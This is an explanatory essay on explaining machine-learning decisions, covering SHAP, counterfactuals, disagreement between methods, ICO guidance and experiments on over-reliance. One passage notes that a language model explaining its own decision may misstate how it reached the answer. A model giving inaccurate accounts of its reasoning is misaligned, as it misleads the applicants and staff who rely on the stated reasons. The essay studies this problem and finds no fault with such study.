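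### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as the players and the gap between a person's score and the average as the winnings.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the program fills in the others from a background group of people. With d features, the contribution of feature j is

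φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the average output changes when j joins, and taking the mean of those changes.

For an additive model, SHAP recovers the model's own terms. Each feature's contribution equals the height of its curve at the person's value minus the curve's average height (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). On the points table, SHAP would therefore give missed payments −39 points, matching the hand calculation above.

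For a black box, the number of sets of features doubles with each added feature and reaches 4,096 with twelve. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, evaluates only a sample of them. Patel used 1,500 sets and averaged each over 40 people, so one explanation took 60,000 runs of the model.

### A worked example with two related features

Suppose a black box estimates an applicant's risk of default from two facts: whether they recently missed a payment and whether their credit card is near its limit.

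| | Card has room | Card near its limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payment | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 30% | 50% |

The two problems tend to occur together. Of ten past applicants, four have both, four have neither, one has only the missed payment and one has only the full card. The average predicted risk across all ten is 28%. A new applicant with both problems has a predicted risk of 50%, so SHAP divides the difference of 22 percentage points between the two problems.

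First the program keeps the missed payment and fills in the card from all ten past applicants. Half of them have a full card, so the average risk is 40% (halfway between 30% and 50%). Then it keeps the full card and fills in the missed payment in the same way, which gives 30%. The missed payment adds 12 points if it comes first (from 28% to 40%) and 20 if it comes second (from 30% to 50%), so its contribution is the mean, 16 points. The card adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its contribution is 6 points.

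The 40% figure was calculated as if only half of the people with a missed payment had a full card, when four out of five do. *Conditional* SHAP fills in the card using only people who also missed a payment, which raises the average from 40% to 46%. By the same reasoning, the 30% becomes 42%. The contributions are now 13 and 9. A team can also compare the applicant with one chosen person instead of the whole group, which changes the answer much more.

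| How the program fills in the other feature | Starting risk | Missed payment | Full card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From all past applicants | 28% | +16 | +6 |
| From past applicants who share the known feature | 28% | +13 | +9 |
| From an applicant with neither problem | 10% | +30 | +10 |
| From an applicant with only a missed payment | 30% | 0 | +20 |

All four rows describe the same model and the same applicant, and the arithmetic is correct in all of them. In the last row, the missed payment contributes nothing because the person used for comparison also missed a payment.

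*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes the ordinary version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data. The conditional version can credit a feature the model ignores. If the risk were 50% after a missed payment and 10% otherwise, whatever the card balance, conditional SHAP would still assign the card 6 of the 20 points to be divided. A refusal letter should not give a reason the model never used, so the ordinary version suits it better. But the ordinary version runs the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in practice, where the output may be arbitrary.

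### Curves for a whole black box

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a black box's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it for years in a job, the program sets everybody's value to 0 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 1 year, 2 years and so on. The height of the curve at value v is

(1/n) Σ f(v, the other features of person i)

At 30 years, the average includes 22-year-olds with 30 years in the same job. An *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plot avoids such impossible combinations. It divides the feature into short intervals, such as 28 to 30 years, and uses only the people whose real value falls within each one. It then calculates how much their predictions change on average when the value moves from the start of the interval to the end. Adding up these changes from left to right gives the curve.

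An average curve can hide effects that differ between cases. *General Pitfalls* illustrates this with invented data in which a feature lowers the outcome for half the cases and raises it equally for the rest. The partial dependence plot, which shows the average effect, was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter. An *individual conditional expectation* plot, which draws a separate line for each case, showed the two opposite trends.

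Global measures of importance also measure different things. In another simulation, a boosted-tree model was trained on 20 features of pure noise. *Permutation importance*, the drop in accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled in the test data, was about zero for every feature. SHAP importance was clearly above zero because the model used the features, even though they did not make its predictions more accurate. In this case, a team would need SHAP to find out what the model relies on and permutation importance to find out which data are worth collecting.

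### Counterfactual search

To find a counterfactual explanation for a black box, a program searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) giving the other decision and x′ being feasible

Here x is the person's record and x′ is the altered one. Feasibility means that facts the person can't change stay the same, age can only rise, and related features change together. Günther and colleagues define the closest counterfactual without this condition, but a counterfactual that requires someone to become younger is useless as advice.

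The distance needs a common scale. Suppose a car insurer refuses a driver, and its model would accept them if they drove 2,000 fewer miles a year or had a car two years newer. In raw numbers, changing the car is a much smaller change, 2 instead of 2,000. If typical drivers differ by 5,000 miles a year and by four years of car age, dividing by these figures gives 0.4 for the mileage and 0.5 for the car, so the program recommends driving less. The driver may still find it easier to replace the car, which is a good reason to offer more than one option.

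Most programs use shortcuts and may miss the closest counterfactual. If 2,000 miles were the smallest change of any kind that passes, the driver would know that every smaller change fails. Without that guarantee, the driver learns only that one altered record passes. In a complicated model, a slightly different record, such as one with 2,100 fewer miles, might not pass. The insurer can check whether similar records also pass by running its model on several hundred records close to the one it recommends.

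An *anchor* is a related kind of explanation that consists of a rule, such as "at least three missed payments and an income under £20,000", and the share of matching cases that receive the same decision.

### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

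Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. They measured feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and also compared the order of the features and the direction of their effects. For a neural network that predicted the COMPAS risk category from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, partly because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three.

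The methods agreed less on news texts, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words had the same rank. On photographs, LIME and SHAP both scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

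LIME and SHAP can disagree about an applicant even when both are correct, because LIME estimates the slope of the model's output near the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a background group. But most of the people who received these explanations had no principled way to tell whether a disagreement came from this difference or from an error.

### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

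*Attribution methods* such as SHAP and LIME give each feature a number. Increasing a feature with a positive number can lower the prediction, even when the calculation is exact, though people easily read the number as advice to increase the feature. Suppose a model predicts the chance of repayment using only years at one address. At ten years the prediction is 90%, against an average of 70%, so SHAP gives the feature +20 points. If the predicted chance peaks at eight years and then falls, another year would lower it.

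Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline and, in an additive model, depend only on each feature's own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, both meet these conditions. Any flexible enough class of models contains two for which such a method gives a feature the same contribution, although the output rises with the feature in one and falls in the other. Knowing only the contribution therefore doesn't guarantee a better-than-random prediction of which way the output will move when the feature changes.

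Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a theorem about every possible model matters for the models people actually train. They used five tables and three image collections, trained ten neural networks on each dataset, and took 20 test cases. To find a feature's true effect, they changed it by up to 10% of its range in both directions and ran the network each time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tables but failed on others, and no method worked well on the images.

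SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of a small change, which is a good reason not to use it for advice on what an applicant should do next.

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation lets its recipient rule out anything about the model's behaviour on other cases. They prove that SHAP does not for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with that person. A deep tree can produce the outputs needed for those SHAP values and still make any predictions on a finite set of other cases. Receiving many explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited. Anchors are informative about deep trees only if every matching case gets the same decision.

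This standard is strict because only what the recipient can rule out with certainty counts. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future work. Their result also applies to additive models whose curves can have unlimited detail, so an additive structure alone does not make one person's contributions informative about other people. Publishing the curves solves that problem for an interpretable model, because anyone can look up the other cases.

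In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a third theorem, that no ranking of strongly related features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. The ranking has to reverse to be faithful to both models, and it can stay the same only by treating the two features as tied.

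When two features in a boosted-tree model have correlation ρ, the one that happens to come first can receive 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, or 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The lasso makes the same arbitrary choice between similar features, so the problem is not limited to SHAP or to black boxes.

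Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP importance. This brings the share of reversals below 1%, and interchangeable features are shown as tied. But if the lender makes decisions with only one of the 25 models, the average does not describe the model that refused the applicant. The lender can avoid this by making decisions with the average of the 25 models' scores, because an applicant's SHAP contributions for that average score are exactly the average of the contributions from the separate models.

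### Tests against known answers

Researchers have proposed more than 400 measures of explanation quality, according to a review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). Many check whether an explanation reproduces the black box's output. Two explanations can do this equally well but give different reasons, like the surrogate trees, one of which uses income and the other postcode.

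Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore create data for which they can calculate the right answer. In their table, three features between 0 and 1 determine a yes-or-no label through a formula with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. They train a neural network on this data, and it reaches 98% precision and recall. To measure each feature's true importance, they lower it by 0.01 and run the network again. This measures how the network itself behaves, even if it hasn't learned the formula correctly. They tested nine methods on tables, images and time series and found significant limitations.

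Which methods do well also depends on how a test defines the correct explanation. Changing an input by one step measures a slope, which favours methods that estimate slopes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead defines a feature's true importance in a linear task as its weight times its distance from its average value, which is what SHAP calculates for a linear model. The test in the TICL³ study compared explanations with the process that generated the data. A good result in one of these tests supports using a method only for the question being tested.

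### When an approximate explanation is enough

People can also deliberately make some tools give misleading reasons. Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept all of this and still find the methods useful. Günther and colleagues themselves consider explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data and finding faults in code. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other checks, and presents a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more often.

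The defence is convincing for finding faults because an engineer can test what the explanation suggests. If SHAP assigns a large contribution to a scanner's mark on an X-ray, the engineer can remove the mark and run the model again. Checking a false alarm takes an hour, while finding a real fault may prevent serious errors. Missed faults are a greater worry, since an explanation that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is sound. But an applicant refused a loan can't run the lender's model, so they act on the explanation in the refusal letter without testing it.

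For a specific question, running the model directly is often better than any attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast a model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to small changes in ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Patel used three times as many runs for a single SHAP explanation.

### Three layers of explanation

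The ICO recommends combining tools to show how the model works, what role the variables play, and what would have to change for a different result.

| Layer | With a points table | With a black box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visualise the model | Print the table | ALE plots, or partial dependence plots with individual curves |
| Show the role of variables and their interactions | Write out the applicant's sum | SHAP or LIME for one result, global importance for the whole model |
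| Show what would change the result | Change a value and add up again | Counterfactual search |

The ICO prioritises local explanations because applicants want to know about their own case, but it considers a global view often critical to getting local explanations right. For example, if an ALE plot fell after eight years at one address, staff would know not to present the +20 points as a reason to stay longer. The third layer works only if the model includes features that people can change. If the model uses only age and past defaults, the applicant can only wait.

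### Checks before release

The ICO wants a team to show by testing that its local explanation tools are informative in its own system. Checking that the contributions add up to the score is not enough. Patel's SHAP contributions added up to within a rounding error because SHAP is designed to make them do so.

A better first test of faithfulness is to run the explanation tool on a model whose workings the team knows. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a set of handcrafted models for this, including one in which extra features cancel the effects of others. The lender can also run the tool on its old points table and compare the results with the real points. To test an explanation of the black box, the lender can replace the feature ranked first with a typical value and see whether the score moves more than when it replaces a random feature. If a letter states that some change would have reversed the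 decision, the lender should run the model with that change before sending the letter.

To check stability, the team first repeats each explanation with different random samples. The rank correlation between two runs in Patel's study was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, so a small difference between two LIME explanations may mean nothing. The team then retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues suggest at least five versions and this test for each pair of features:

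Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of models)

Suppose the importance of income minus that of the debt ratio is 4, −3, 5, −2 and 1 units in five versions. The average difference is 1 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so Z is about 0.6. This is below the threshold of 1.96, so the team should report the two features as tied.

Checking whether explanation methods agree is useful only when they are used to answer the same question with the same baseline. The team can count how often the methods give the same top three reasons, with the same direction for each. When the methods conflict, staff should test the explanations by running the model directly instead of picking the one they prefer. Agreement is weaker evidence than a direct test because two methods may make the same mistake on unrealistic combinations of values.

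Computing time limits how many of these checks a team can run. At Patel's rate of 2.5 seconds per SHAP explanation, explanations for 10,000 applicants take about seven hours, and repeating them for 25 retrained models takes about a week on the same computer. Faster versions of SHAP for tree-based models reduce this time considerably. Explaining an additive model's prediction takes one lookup per feature and gives the same result every time.

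## How should explanations reach people, and do they help?

A tested explanation is still only a list of features and numbers. Before it can help an applicant, somebody has to turn "missed payments: 3, −45 points" into a reason and decide who should receive it and when. The last three of the six tasks in the British guidance cover this work.

### From statistical output to reasons

In the ICO's *Task 4*, the implementer first reads the explanation of one result alongside the global picture of the model. They then check which of the model's correlations make sense for the person concerned. The ICO knows of no simple technical tool for this step. Finally, they combine the factors that make sense with what else they know about the person and state how together these support the decision.

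The ICO gives the example of a job candidate who spent several years caring for family full-time. A model rejects the candidate because, in its data, long periods of unemployment are associated with poor performance at work. The reviewer has to ask whether that pattern applies to a carer, and may decide that it does not. In another example, a model predicts a high risk of lung cancer for a patient who does not smoke. The doctor knows that relatives share genes and surroundings, and so treats the patient's family history as a strong reason in this case.

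Choosing among the model's correlations in this way can make the explanation unfaithful. If the reviewer thinks the employment gap should not count and leaves it out of the letter, the candidate receives a sensible explanation that does not match the actual basis for the decision. The reviewer has to correct the decision as well. This is easy with a points table, because the reviewer can cancel the deduction and recalculate the score. With a black box, the reviewer would have to run the model on an altered record that describes a different career from the candidate's.

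A workbook that summarises the guidance of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute contains a harder case for training sessions. In it, a fictional council uses logistic regression to predict whether a child will enter care within six months of a referral. A care worker has to explain to the Smith family why the council took their child. The family's data include two earlier referrals and a parent's criminal record. According to the case notes, the parents blame the referrals on an angry neighbour, and the criminal record dates from a political demonstration two decades ago.

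The council's model has only a yes-or-no feature for criminal records, so it treats a demonstrator with a record and a violent offender alike. The care worker can tell the two apart, but will think to do so only if they know the feature doesn't distinguish between offences. A truthful explanation would state how the record affected the score and how much weight the care worker then gave it.

### What each audience needs, and when

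The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* describes a series of translations, from the development team to staff and managers, and then to decision recipients and outside auditors. Each audience needs different information.

| Audience | What they need | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Global explanations, the history of the data, and cases the model got wrong | While building the system, and again after every retraining |
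| Implementer | The result and its uncertainty, the main reasons, and the system's known limits | Training before first use, and the reasons before each decision |
| Decision recipient | How the system works and who is responsible; later, the reasons and a way to challenge them | Partly before the decision, the rest with it |
| Auditor | Design records, test results, and evidence that the system can produce each type of explanation | During an audit, from records that staff made at the time |

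Compliance staff usually need only a general understanding of the model, but they need much more detail when they handle a complaint. An organisation that buys its model from a supplier is still mainly responsible for explaining the results. If the product has no built-in explanations, the buyer may need a second model to provide them, and these may not accurately reflect how the first model works.

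*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that clinicians particularly want an explanation when the AI's result differs from their own judgement. Some saw less need for one, because doctors often cannot explain their own diagnoses either. Software could therefore give brief reasons when the clinician and the model agree, and fuller ones when they disagree. But clinicians would then see only brief reasons when they and the model agree on a wrong answer.

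The ICO's *Task 6* recommends *layering* explanations for decision recipients. The organisation puts the most important explanations in a first layer and the others in a second or third that is easy to reach, such as an expandable section on a web page. A lender's first layer might give the main reasons for a refusal and the name of a team that can review it. The second could list the records behind those reasons, and the third could give the model's error rates and fairness test results.

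Layering should prevent information fatigue, but many people will never open the second layer, so anything they need to notice a mistake belongs in the first. If the name of the phone company that reported three missed payments appears only behind a link, an applicant who never had a contract with that company may miss the error. The ICO bases its advice on engagement with industry and does not report an experiment comparing layered explanations with complete ones.

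Some information can reach people before the decision. A cancer clinic can tell patients how it tested its system, who is responsible for the diagnosis, which of their data it will use, and what a false alarm could mean for them. Afterwards, the doctor can explain whether the output makes sense for the patient and whether the system treated similar patients consistently. Some lenders can go further and show people, before they apply, which factors matter.

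The ICO wants organisations to treat the explanation as the start of a conversation. People should be able to discuss the decision with a competent human, even if they only want to understand it. The information given in advance should appear on the same platform as the decision, so people can find everything in one place. The Equality Act 2010 may also require organisations to adapt the format for disabled people.

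### Training the implementers

The ICO's *Task 5* focuses on two opposite errors. In *decision-automation bias*, staff trust the output too much and stop noticing its faults. Some may also fear being blamed if they overrule the system and are wrong. In *automation-distrust bias*, staff disregard a useful output because they are sceptical of AI in general.

The training should cover how machine learning works, what staff cannot infer about an individual from statistical generalisations, and how to read signs of uncertainty such as error bars. It should also explain that measures of performance can conflict. A loan model that refuses more people will usually miss fewer future defaulters but turn away more people who would have repaid, so which model counts as "more accurate" depends partly on which error the lender considers worse. The ICO advises trainers not to describe AI systems as if they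 were human.

Training can do little to offset bad incentives. If a manager investigates every loan an officer approved against the model's advice, but none the officer refused in line with it, officers will soon learn to agree with the model. The ICO therefore asks for clear accountability as well as training, so that staff must give good reasons whether they follow the model's output or depart from it.

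### Explanations worded by language models

A language model can turn a table of contributions into a letter, adapt the letter to its reader, and answer follow-up questions, which suits the idea of explanation as a conversation. It can also introduce errors. Suppose a refused applicant has −45 points for missed payments and +10 for income. The language model might attribute the refusal to "missed payments and a modest income", even though income raised the score. It might add that missed payments show poor budgeting, a causal claim that the contributions don't support, or promise that one year without missed payments will be enough, which nobody has tested.

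These errors are easier to detect than errors in most generated text because the correct values are stored. A program can extract every claim from the letter (the feature, the direction of its effect and its size), compare it with the stored contributions, and hold back any letter that omits a main reason, reverses one or adds one that isn't in the record. If another language model extracts the claims, it can also make mistakes, so staff still have to read a sample of the letters. Sentences planned in advance, like those of Huynh and colleagues, avoid most of these errors but cannot answer an unexpected question. A lender could use planned sentences for the letter and a language model only for questions, linking each answer to the stored record.

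The check works only when the language model is describing a calculation made by another system. When a language model makes the decision itself and then explains it, there is no stored calculation to compare with the text, and the hint experiments described earlier give good reason to doubt that the explanation is accurate. An explanation that misstates how the model reached its answer could not serve as the reason in a refusal letter. It can still help a reader decide better if it contains a sound argument for the answer, because the reader can check that argument.

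### Five aims that results often blur

People who ask whether explanations work may have any of five aims in mind, and each needs its own test.

| Aim | A possible test |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding | Can people predict the model's output for a new case? |
| Trust | How confident do people say they are in the model? |
| Better decisions | Are people right more often than with the model's answer alone? |
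| Catching errors | Do people reject the answers that are wrong? |
| Ability to contest | Can people find a mistake in their own case and have it corrected? |

Trust differs from the others because more of it is good only if the model deserves it. An explanation can improve decisions on average while making staff less likely to catch the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and staff accept 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. They keep 64 right answers and correct 4 wrong ones, so they decide 68 cases correctly. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 95% of all answers, they decide 77 cases correctly (76 + 1) but catch one error instead of four. Reporting only the average would make the explanation look like a success and hide the three additional people affected by uncaught errors.

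To measure reliance properly, an experiment has to record what people would have decided without the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when the person's first decision and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right:

| First decision | AI's advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
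| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If a person's first decision, made before seeing the AI's advice, agrees with that advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Experiments that show the advice from the start have this problem in every case, because participants never make a decision without it.

### Do people who understand a model spot its mistakes?

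Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants used a linear regression to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone given a model saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not.

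The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the best guesses, so the simple presentation helped them understand it. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people with any model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

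The last apartment was made up and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave the same result, so New York's unusual prices were not the cause.

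Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People who understood the model might also have anchored on their own accurate guess of its prediction, which was a bad starting point. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, no longer asked them to guess the prediction, and it warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the model's weights corrected it less than those who didn't, as before. The warning made people correct the model more whether or not they saw the weights, and the weights no longer made a significant difference.

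The participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars and had not seen the model before. A loan officer who has used the same points table for years may know its weak spots. The study still counts against a common argument for interpretable models, that anyone who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. The weights shown were exactly the ones the model used, and two features are few enough to follow, but participants also had to notice that the weights did not suit this apartment.

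The researchers themselves used the weights to find the fault. They could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. A developer has time to look for whole classes of cases in which a model fails, while an implementer is working on a single case. The same weights can therefore help the developer and distract the implementer.

Developers do not always find such faults either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model, a tool for interpreting it, and census data with planted problems. Six used charts from an additive model, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. For most of the problems, the researchers asked directly about the altered features.

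| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
| --- | --- |
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit current predictions | 10 of 11 |
| The model had misclassified 20 people, whose explanations could suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had the average age, 38, in their place | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
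| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues planted the age 38 in the records of people with high incomes, so the model's predictions jumped at exactly that age. Seven of the 11 participants did not identify the cause, even when asked about age and income. Eleven people are too few for precise rates, but the researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the study, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they had received standard tutorials. Many were inclined to release the model despite noticing suspicious features, and some still were after seeing manipulated, nonsensical explanations. This was less common among more experienced participants.

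A tutorial was not enough for data scientists, so a training day may not be enough for an organisation's implementers. The organisation can test them as Kaur and colleagues did, by planting a few faults in practice cases and counting how many the implementers find.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A model with an obvious bias should be an easy test of whether explanations help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians used symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure.

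The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmap explanations, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

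| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the ordinary one did good, and the heatmaps did not reliably reduce the harm. They recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% range from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may undo more than half of the damage or add to it. The ranges for the ordinary model with and without heatmaps also overlap, so the increase from 2.9 to 4.4 may be due to chance.

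One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, whereas a doctor looking for pneumonia would examine the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour says there that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. From a coloured patch over the ribs, the clinician has to work out that the heatmap is highlighting bone, that the bone indicates age, and that the model is guessing from age. A points table with a row for "aged 80 or over" would show the use of age directly, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

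### Confidence without accuracy

People's opinion of an explanation can be a poor guide to its effect. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or text written by a language model. They could change their answer each time. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

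An experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. The doctors prescribed doses of two drugs, sometimes with an AI's suggestion and sometimes also with a simple list of the features that contributed most to it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the list did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so a hospital would have learned almost nothing about that effect from a satisfaction survey.

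Some explanations improve both understanding and trust. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not clinicians, and higher scores on these measures don't mean that anyone would make a better diagnosis. The review rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed as having a low risk of bias.

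### When do explanations improve decisions?

Cohen and colleagues also compared different kinds of help between groups of 20 people. On the visual puzzles, people who worked alone got 24.6% right, and groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer made a reliable difference. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so anyone who always copied its answer would have scored 60%.

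The result was very different with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, although the AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Help | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
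| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, so they did more than persuade. People with these explanations still missed more than half of the AI's errors. The groups were small, and the result covers only one model's explanations of ten questions. Cohen and colleagues measured how people performed but did not measure whether the explanations matched how the model reached its answers.

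A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question in front of them. A careful reader can notice when the explanation of a logic question relies on a premise that isn't in the passage. But to check a description of a visual pattern, readers may have to solve most of the puzzle themselves. If so, "three missed payments" would help someone who has the payment records at hand, while a heatmap would help only someone who already knows where the evidence should be. This account fits the results above, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

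*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a positive result, but it included only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that merely made people more likely to follow advice would also have improved accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses earlier data on people who tried to spot deceptive texts and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also estimates that people could have gained much more by making the best possible use of the information in the texts, about 10% in one of the two studies it examines and 15% in the other.

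Experts often gain little from the explanation itself. In one experiment from the review of medical imaging, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

Reviews of many experiments provide little evidence that explanations usually improve decisions. Rosenberger and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues (2022) and Haag (2024) both concluded that improvements in performance could not be attributed to explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a broader meta-analysis, covers people working with AI in general. It distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person does better with AI than alone, from *synergy*, in which the two together also do better than the AI alone. It found no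 synergy on average, as combinations did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

The LSAT group with explanations scored 72.5%, against 60% for the AI alone. It is unknown whether this counts as synergy, because no group answered the questions without help. Some combinations may still work well for particular tasks, even if there is no synergy on average. But the lack of average synergy does mean that an organisation can't justify a weak model by pointing to the person who reviews its output.

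### Measures against over-reliance

The warning about unusual apartments has some of the best evidence, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned whether people saw it. A lender could adapt it by training a second program to recognise applications unlike those in its training data. The difficulty is that a real system could raise false alarms, whereas the experiment showed warnings only on apartments designed to make the model err. If a real system flagged one application in five, mostly without cause, staff would probably learn to ignore the warnings. The warning also cannot help with common cases that the model gets wrong.

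Another measure is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the model's. In the third of the apartment experiments, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before learning there would be a model. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's errors than people who did not. The evidence is indirect because the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first estimate.

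Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer takes time. If a loan officer needs ten minutes to assess an application independently, thirty applications take five hours before anyone looks at a score. People may also cling to their first answer when it is wrong. In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer.

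People's first judgements also become less independent as they learn the model. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the weights of the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions, presumably because they had learned how much it added for each bathroom. An officer who knows the points table by heart may likewise base a first judgement on it. A lender could instead ask officers to read the application and write down anything unusual before they open the score. This takes less time than a full first judgement and directs their attention to information the model may lack.

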